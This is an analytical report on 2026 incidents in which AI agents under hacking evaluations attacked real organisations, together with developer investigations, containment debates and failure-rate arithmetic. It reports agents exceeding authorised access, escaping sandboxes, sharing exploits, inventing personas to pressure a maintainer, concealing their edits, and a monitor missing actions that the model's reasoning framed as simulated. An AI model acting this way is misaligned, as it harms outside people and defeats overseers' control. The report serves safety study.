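Weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems also help explain how far the agents got. The agents exploited flaws in how it processed datasets, which Hugging Face fixed after the attack. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend response had been slower.

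### Whether the problem was routine

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also says the cheating is part of a long-standing problem that affects all frontier models.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI treats a deep alignment problem as a routine engineering one. He argues that the combination of broken tasks and persistent models was not just bad luck, because developers will always include some broken tasks by mistake and they make models persistent on purpose. In his view, closing loopholes one at a time is not enough if the model keeps looking for new ones.

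Several of METR's findings support him. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours soon joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then reasoned that it still served the goal. Others refused, but their refusals did not stop the group.

OpenAI's best evidence is an experiment it ran afterwards. When it gave models the instructions and software from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that ordinary measures can make a large difference, although OpenAI calls the experiment preliminary. But one hundredth of the 700 agents in the attack would still be seven, and METR credits a single agent with finding both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way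 to read secrets from the company's servers.

The incident can't show whether OpenAI's methods will work on more capable models. Mowshowitz himself thinks many of the company's planned steps are good, and better than he expected. But if he is right that nobody can yet reliably train this behaviour out of models, OpenAI's security choices look worse, because a company that can't rely on training to prevent the behaviour has more reason to contain its models well and to stop when containment fails.

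### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's promises were at different stages when it described them on 26 August:

- It had removed the package service from the research sandboxes and cut their outgoing connections in July. It was still restricting internet access across the rest of its research systems.
- High-risk code from models would have to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI was still introducing this.
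- Monitors would have to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it used tools in training or evaluations. This rule was already in force.
- After a severe alert, staff would have to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI had connected its monitors to a system that contacts staff at any hour.
- OpenAI was developing a way to stop any type of test across the whole company, and automatic shutdowns for cases when staff don't respond.
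- It was writing clearer rules on which teams must hear about a misbehaving model and who may stop or restart a run.
- New training would reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
- OpenAI's own models would regularly attack its research systems to find weaknesses. The first assessments had begun.

The rule on pausing addresses the failure of 27 June. Staff had established that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to stop the test if they had classed the alert as severe. Removing the package service closes the route that the agents used in July, although other shared services could also have flaws.

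Besides slowing its research, OpenAI paused some training, and by late August only some research had resumed under the new controls.

Most of the evidence that OpenAI delivered all this comes from the company itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about the incident, but METR's assessment did not cover the remedies. OpenAI announced a security sprint in November, which suggests it at least kept using its models to test its defences. It could make the rule on pausing easier to check by publishing how many severe alerts it receives and how often staff stop a run within the 30 minutes.

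## Test models mistakenly connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever reached outside a test. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September. The models' test environments were open to the internet by mistake, so the models did not need to escape them.

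In all four cases the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and find the flag. Irregular, the outside testing firm, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's test, the hacking filters were off.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
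| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to quit, then took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
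| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

The models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had time to step in.

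### Two searches through old tests

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On Monday it told Irregular and contacted the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic told the public on Thursday 30 July.

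The response was quick once the search had started, but the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, removed the package automatically within an hour.

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for suspicious transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found these runs in August because it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. They contained the fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

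Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude might have got online, so six out of 141,006 is not the rate at which a connected model attacks outsiders. Claude is also an imperfect judge of its own runs. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident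 again, so it can detect such cases, but it could have missed a similar one.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were offline, so they could reasonably mistake the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real.

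A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

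The new explanation relies heavily on resampling. Researchers return to a chosen point in the record of a run, change something the model has seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then behaves differently, what they changed probably mattered to the original decision.

Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Within its first 70 actions, it decided to publish its package. It then took more than 1,300 further actions to get it published, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. In its written reasoning, it mostly called the internet a simulation. But when Anthropic showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

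The resampling experiment tested whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack. Researchers added evidence that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model was therefore willing to attack while seriously unsure whether its target was real.

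Reminding the model of the rules worked better when the reminder was recent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message stating which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic had suggested in July that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true if the model reads the rule before it starts on a plan, but over a run of nearly 1,900 actions, a rule given at the start could lose its effect.

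The same method undermined the July post's most encouraging example. Researchers replayed the moment when the internal research model recognised a real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It might still have stopped later, but the original outcome looks lucky. In another experiment, the researchers gave this model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. When they restarted it from the point where its target had shut down, it used the command every time, within four turns.

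Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. Making the company look more real had no effect. An operator's note that access was prohibited stopped every attack, so a single sentence might have been enough for this model.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, and each replay started partway through a run that had already gone wrong. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state, and found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements. The conclusion about recklessness is better supported than any conclusion about what the model believed, because it is based on what the model did.

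The revised explanation is also less flattering to Anthropic than the first, because misalignment is a defect in the product, while a misunderstanding with a contractor is easy to fix and reveals little about Claude. That makes the revision more believable, though it still comes from the company under examination.

Outside confirmation is limited so far. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access than OpenAI did, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, and METR doesn't appear to have published findings from it yet. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a different matter under tighter conditions. It was based only on the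 company's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

### The training that Anthropic left out

Part of the misalignment traces back to a decision about how to train Mythos 5. During training, Anthropic had early versions of a few exercises designed to teach a model to respect boundaries. In one type, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes a task impossible, then reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. The second version also had new penalties for asking unnecessary questions.

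The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the decline was within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and has expanded them.

This was a trade-off. The protection existed, at least in rough form, but people at Anthropic compared the two versions and chose the more useful one. It is less clear whether that was a bad choice given what they knew. The exercises were unproven, there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and the measured loss was small.

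But the comparison favoured usability from the start. Employees could notice a more helpful model within a day. The benefit of the boundary training would show up mainly in rare situations, and Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated elements and had no permitted solution. A small difference on tests that leave out the dangerous case is weak evidence that two models are about equally safe. Outsiders also bore the consequences of the error, while Anthropic and its customers got the more usable model.

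How much the decision mattered is unclear. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more of this training. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the experiment seems to have used a broader set of exercises than Anthropic had when it made the decision, so the original exercises would probably have helped less.

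Older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on that scale, which suggests the omission wasn't the only cause. But when Anthropic simulated a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and no other model exceeded 39%. The two newest models in that comparison, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so in about a third of runs. Anthropic has not found a single root cause. The decision also concerned only Mythos 5, so it can't explain the other three incidents.

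### What Irregular's role shows about outsourced testing

None of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline, as Anthropic believed they were. Isolating them was technically possible, and someone could easily have checked the isolation by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment before starting. Anthropic also understood why isolation mattered, since it told its models that they were isolated. Yet according to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until the July review.

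Anthropic describes a misunderstanding and mentions no decision to accept the risk, which suggests neglect. It has not explained which company was supposed to close the connection. It said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible, which is a good way to approach repairs, but outsiders still can't tell who made which mistake.

The weakness more likely lay in how the two companies divided the work than in a lack of expertise. Irregular specialises in testing AI models, and some of its staff contributed to the draft SL5 standard. But Irregular built the environment while Anthropic wrote the prompt describing it, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking that the description was true. This arrangement lasted from January to July, through four exercises and four models.

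Meanwhile, in April, Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By Anthropic's own account, this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Unreleased models with their safeguards removed were therefore running in places that the new protections didn't cover. When a developer hands such a model to a contractor, its protection depends on the security of the contractor's test environment.

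Anthropic made at least one mistake unrelated to Irregular's network. In the January incident, the model tried to quit as soon as its target became unreachable, but the quit command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its own testing software. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. These eight attempts would have been an easy warning sign to look for. The later experiment with the internal research model suggests that a working quit command can prevent this kind of attack.

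By the end of August, Anthropic had paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and restarted them under new rules. Testers must now:

- keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision
- confirm that each exercise has a solution
- state what the model may and may not do
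- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false, as it did in all four incidents. The company adopted most of these measures within about a month, so they were available before the incidents. But it delayed some of its higher-risk training for several weeks while it built similar monitoring there.

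Anthropic says that outside firms offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and an independent tester has less reason to report favorable results. But a firm that works for several developers can repeat the same configuration error for all of them, and each client may assume that another has checked. Developers can address this by inspecting the boundary between the test environment and the internet themselves for every test, even when another firm built the environment.

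### Meta, Google and Mistral

Similar cases at other companies came out in the following weeks. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed intrusions by its Gemini model during tests in May. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The French developer Mistral noticed its model's behaviour and cut it off.

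Protections were available in all of these cases, since isolating a test and monitoring it live are ordinary measures. It is less certain what the companies knew. Google ran its tests about two months before OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not have learned from that case, although hacking is an obvious risk in a test of hacking ability. Google disclosed its own case about four months after the tests. How bad that delay looks depends on when Google discovered the intrusion.

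Mistral has far less money than Google or Meta, so if it could catch a model in the act, they could probably afford live monitoring too. Mistral would deserve more credit if it already had that monitoring before July, when every developer received a clear warning.

Several competitors had the same kind of failure within a few months, which points more to a habit shared across the industry than to one careless team. Developers had treated hacking tests as harmless because the targets were fictional. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The habit helps explain each company's mistake, although the missing protection would have been no more expensive because of it.

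### When the internet access was intended

Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. A fifth case, again involving Mythos 5, is harder to prevent because the internet connection was deliberate. It happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute wanted to measure what a model could do under the same conditions as a human attacker, and its agents needed to download tools.

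According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44.

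The nine runs weren't independent failures, though. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This concealment made the run more troubling than the incidents in Irregular's environments, where Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

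UK AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic had. On the morning of 28 July its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI published its report a week later. By then it had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But the alarm came from general network monitoring up to three days after the behaviour began, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself.

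The institute says it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had an alternative, because it already used finer-grained network restrictions in all its other evaluations. It has since stopped giving agents open access by default, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. In some of the runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

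UK AISI sells no models and has no investors, so its case is evidence that this kind of failure doesn't require a commercial motive. People who want a realistic test, and who have run many earlier ones without trouble, can fail in the same way. That weakens the argument that competition caused the similar failures at the developers, although competition may still have made them less careful.

The agents in these tests used a connection that the institute had given them and stayed out of its other systems, so no containment barrier failed. Stricter containment would have worked only by removing access that the test was meant to include. Finer controls could do better, for instance by letting an agent download from a site but not post to it. But the worst attack took place on GitHub, where programmers' agents have legitimate reasons to post. When an agent needs the same access for its job as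 it would for an attack, safety depends on its judgement and on whoever is watching it.

The institute next examined the agent's judgement. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no real internet access. Into the agent's summary of its earlier work, they inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

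This supports Anthropic's September findings with a different incident and team, although the two organisations shared results as they worked. It also shows the problem extends beyond one model or company. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. Giving an agent an instruction or asking it a question is therefore a poor test of what it will do twenty steps into a difficult task.

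The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. That may be progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement comes partly from the model suspecting it was in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. That rule can work for tests, where the tester decides what the model can reach, but it is much harder to apply to agents that customers use on the open internet.

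## Whether keeping a capable model contained is a solved problem

UK AISI's rule is that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This rule is useful only if someone can build such an environment. Many security practitioners say engineers have known how to build one for decades, while some AI safety researchers expect containment to fail as models improve. The practitioners are largely right about sealed environments, but the researchers have a stronger case when a model needs tools or the internet to do its work.

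### The practitioners' argument

In October 2026 the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals about the escapes. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-narrated blog, relays their main points. Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the developers "are not as good as they think they are". Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said of the Hugging Face incident that "there literally was a hole that was exploited", and blamed the way OpenAI had configured its containment. Dan Wallach of RAND said the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". That is true of OpenAI, but Hugging Face noticed and shut the agents out.

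The professionals believed developers made these mistakes because they treat cybersecurity as part of AI safety, a field in which they consider themselves the experts, and so reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CSO Online's requests for comment.

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team saw similar breakouts in 2019. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the company's prototype was running on a co-founder's home network when it used a factory password it had found on the web to log in to a device. A misconfigured firewall then let it leave the home network and scan other systems.

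The practitioners' argument has three premises:

1. Long-established controls would have stopped these incidents.
2. The developers could afford those controls.
3. The developers knew about them.

If all three are true, the failures came from trade-offs or neglect, not technical limits. This argument covers only the incidents so far. Hermes goes further and calls containment "a solved problem", a claim that would also have to hold for next year's models and for agents that work for customers.

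### Whether established controls would have worked

An offline environment would have prevented all four incidents in Irregular's tests, so the first premise is true of them. OpenAI's case is less simple because some of its controls worked. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the service for installing software packages, which OpenAI had deliberately connected to the internet.

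Michael Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that a real air gap, meaning complete separation from other networks, has no such exit. Bell would put the package service, its stored files and the logging system inside the boundary, with no route out. An agent that found a zero-day in the package service still couldn't reach the internet through it, so the zero-days don't refute the first premise.

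Joshua Wright, a SANS instructor, said he had found no new techniques in the attack, at a July panel described in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. The individual flaws were new, but stealing credentials and moving between machines are old methods, and defenders can make both harder without knowing which flaw an intruder will use.

However, Bell doesn't think existing sandboxes are good enough. He said that containers, a common way to separate programs on one computer, were designed for buggy software, "not to hold an adversary that actively hunts for flaws". Anthropic's experience is more encouraging. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's mature, widely used isolation tools held, while the parts it built itself failed. But most agents in products aren't trying to get out, so this is a weaker test than ExploitGym.

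Developers' general reply to the first premise is that nobody can list every route a model might find. AI executives told Mills (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026) that models often get past guardrails with techniques that may never have occurred to a human. This is a good argument against relying on a list of forbidden actions, but a much weaker one against a rule that blocks every connection except a few named ones, because whoever writes that rule doesn't have to imagine the others.

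Limiting a model to named connections can still let data reach an attacker, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic fixed the flaw by also checking whose account each request used.

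The company now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. Someone therefore has to list what a model could do at each address, and this smaller list can also be incomplete. The task is manageable for a service that only delivers software packages, but much harder for a site such as GitHub, where people can publish code, send messages and open accounts.

### What isolation costs

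A company can avoid this problem by approving no outside addresses. But the sandbox usually only carries out the model's commands while the model runs on other servers, so the two would still need a connection. To remove that connection, the developer would have to run a copy of the model on separate hardware inside the air gap, and would then have another copy of the weights to guard.

For a hacking test with a simulated target, most of the work of containment is preparation. Engineers have to choose the software packages in advance, copy them into the environment and keep them up to date. OpenAI says that some of its research needed a browser or package downloads, but it also says that the restrictions already varied by type of work. It could therefore have restricted its hacking tests more tightly without imposing the same limits on every researcher.

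OpenAI says its security work after the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". That work included a pause in training and changes across its research systems, so the statement doesn't show what it would have cost to seal one test. A second, stricter environment would have needed its own maintenance, but a company of OpenAI's size could probably have afforded it.

Isolation can also make a test less informative. Irregular argued in August that a realistic test of a model's ability to attack requires internet access (reported in Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular*, 2026). Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model that can't may score too low.

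This argument doesn't excuse the four incidents in Irregular's own environments, because Anthropic meant those tests to be offline. It is a better defence of UK AISI, which opened the connection deliberately. A tester could also give the model saved copies of tools and web pages inside a sealed environment. Running the same tasks with and without that material would show how much it affects the score. But saved pages go out of date, and a capable model may recognise the simulation and behave differently.

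Containment sacrifices more usefulness in products, where customers pay for what an agent can access. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can do little damage there, but it also can't open the files on a user's computer. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says this access made its developers more productive.

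Containment can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, and any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. The company then moved the part that directs the agent outside the machine and kept only code execution inside. It says the change had little effect on security.

Isolation sometimes makes work easier, contrary to some developers' claim that security slows people down. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84% because users no longer had to approve actions that could do little harm.

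Whether a control is affordable also depends on whose losses count. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out in a commentary that Hugging Face "never signed up" for the risks of OpenAI's test.

### What developers knew

The third premise has strong support in Anthropic's case. In its May article, the company wrote that Claude models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It advised other builders to restrict an agent's environment first and rely on the model's behaviour second.

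In an internal Anthropic exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The company concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped, because the request came from the user and looked like ordinary work. Two months after Anthropic published this advice, its models were still running in Irregular's open environments.

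The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers founded, also published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. But a developer can know about a control without having finished installing it. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, Anthropic's safety roadmap includes among its goals limiting outgoing traffic to approved destinations and preventing accidental exposure of the company's systems to the internet.

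Practitioners may exaggerate how obvious the danger was. Alderson wrote in January about the problems of sandboxing agents, but he expected trouble from ordinary users with badly configured sandboxes and was surprised to see it at frontier developers. Antani's 2019 story shows that people who build hacking agents knew the agents could go where they weren't meant to. But his prototype needed a factory password and a faulty firewall, so it gave little warning that a model would find several zero-days and share them with hundreds of others.

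OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. But it was running ExploitGym because it did not know how well its new model could hack. That uncertainty gave it a reason to assume the model might be very good at hacking, and to choose an environment that could contain such a model.

All three premises are true of the Irregular incidents and mostly true of OpenAI's. The first is false for the worst of UK AISI's runs, in which the agent misused access that the test was meant to give it.

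### Why rare failures still happen

Developers run so many tests that a very reliable sandbox can still fail somewhere. If each run escapes with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one escape in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and n is 141,006, the number of runs in Anthropic's first search. The probability that no run escapes is 0.99999 to the power of 141,006, or about 24%, so the probability of at least one escape is about 76%. To reduce that probability to 1%, the developer would need a p of about 1 in 14 million.

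Anthropic found six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude broke into outside systems. That rate is four times the p in the example, but it doesn't measure how often models escape, because these models already had an open connection.

The six runs weren't independent either. Four of them came from the same exercise, and runs that use the same model, task and network have the same weaknesses.

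A long period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety if escapes cluster than if runs are independent. Suppose the 141,006 runs fall into 1,000 batches of about 141, and either every run in a batch escapes or none does. If p is still 1 in 100,000 for each run, the probability of any escape falls from 76% to about 1%. The average number of escapes remains 1.4 because each failure, though rarer, now involves about 141 runs.

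Containment is harder when agents can communicate, because each agent gets its own chance to find a way out and one success then helps the others. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the Hugging Face incident for Redwood Research, points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but a shared service that let them leave messages undid much of the benefit.

Practitioners can use the same calculation to argue for isolation. Training and filters always leave some chance of failure, and repeated attempts make at least one failure more likely. In one benchmark, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. An air gap removes the network connection, so it has no comparable failure rate for escapes over the network.

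When a sealed environment fails, the most likely reason is that somebody forgot to seal it, which exposes every run inside. Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect frontier developers to set the standard for "designing systems that assume human error". An automatic check that blocks each run if it finds an open connection would meet that standard and take little effort.

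### Tens of thousands of cases

In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said these included escaping sandboxes, creating message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. The cases came from internal tests and real use.

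The total includes failed attempts, and some cases came from exercises in which the companies tried to provoke bad behaviour. Most had caused no known real-world harm. The few more serious cases included OpenAI's agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breaching an Australian government website.

The total is weak evidence of how often models misbehave, because Mills doesn't give the number of runs it came from. 30,000 cases would be 10% of 300,000 runs, but less than 0.01% of 481 million, the number of transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. The total is a better guide to workload, since people or other models have to examine each case, and Mills's sources expected it to grow.

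Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where it couldn't complete the task without escaping. That figure includes failed attempts. The tests were deliberately adversarial, so the figure probably overstates how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

Still, developers also create such conditions by accident. Some of ExploitGym's tasks may have had no solution, and in two of the incidents in Irregular's environments the model had lost access to its target. If the 1.5% rate applied to such tasks and the runs were independent, 46 runs would give an even chance of at least one attempt, and 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, as Opus 5.5 apparently did in UK AISI's simulation, so the true rate could be higher.

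### Access that a model is supposed to have

Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents in UK AISI's test didn't need to escape from anything, because their access went beyond what they were authorized to do.

Antani and Evan Peña, of the security start-up Armadin, recommend that companies treat agents as insider threats, give each one only the permissions it needs and record everything it does. This is sensible advice, and Armadin's experience supports it. In a simple hacking exercise, one of its agents tried to break out of the virtual machine to look for the flag on the system outside. Peña said his team "had to learn" how to add context, guardrails and rules of engagement.

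No organisation has eliminated insider threats. Employers can limit what employees have access to, but they can't reliably stop them from misusing the access their jobs require. AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than employees, since a developer can read their written reasoning and test the same model thousands of times before trusting it. But they are also harder to supervise because they work faster than people can follow and every copy of a model has the same faults.

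Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thinks that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if developers do nothing else. She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search hard for weaknesses if they have the same motivations. Her argument is strongest for environments with a package service, a browser or some other connection, because a more skilled agent is more likely to find a flaw in that connection. Greater skill helps much less against a network that isn't connected to anything else.

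Cotra wants developers and governments to develop methods and minimum standards so that models are no longer inclined to cheat. OpenAI has moved in the same direction and, according to CyberScoop, concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. At the SANS panel, by contrast, Ciaran Martin, who directs the institute's network of security leaders, said the model had done what it was told and should not have been able to. He spoke before METR reported that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. He was right that the attack should have been impossible, but fixing the environment would not have changed how the model behaves when a customer gives it access.

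Developers also can't contain a model once they publish its weights. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox in August to fetch the answers from GitHub. Anyone who runs a copy of such a model has to contain it themselves.

Containment is solved for a test that needs no outside connection, and a developer whose model escapes from such a test has been neglectful or has accepted a poor trade-off. When the work needs packages, a browser or customers' files, containment is possible but has significant drawbacks, and the developer should be able to explain why it left each connection open. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model won't misuse access it needs for its work. That is a technical limit, but the developer still chooses how much access to give the model.

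## Whether warnings about dangerous AI are marketing

Frontier developers warn that their models are becoming harder to control, and they earn money from those models. Critics often dismiss the warnings as marketing, but the word can mean any of three things:

1. The warnings benefit the company by bringing it customers, investors, political influence or favourable regulation.
2. The warnings exaggerate the danger.
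3. The company doesn't believe what it says.

Even if AI developers benefit from warning about dangerous AI, their warnings aren't necessarily false or insincere. A maker of smoke alarms benefits from warning people about house fires, but fires really are dangerous, and its managers probably believe the warnings. A company can also exaggerate sincerely, since people who spend their careers on a technology may overrate its power.

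Sales and laws can show whether a warning benefited the company that gave it, and tests by outsiders can show whether it was accurate. Judging whether the company believes its warnings requires looking at what its staff say in private and what it gives up because of them.

### From GPT-2 to the dispute with David Sacks

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

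The danger from GPT-2 turned out to be small, and people still cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. But OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment, not as a response to a proven threat. It also had no commercial product at the time. The attention may have helped it raise money, including the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in July 2019, though there is no evidence that the warning persuaded Microsoft.

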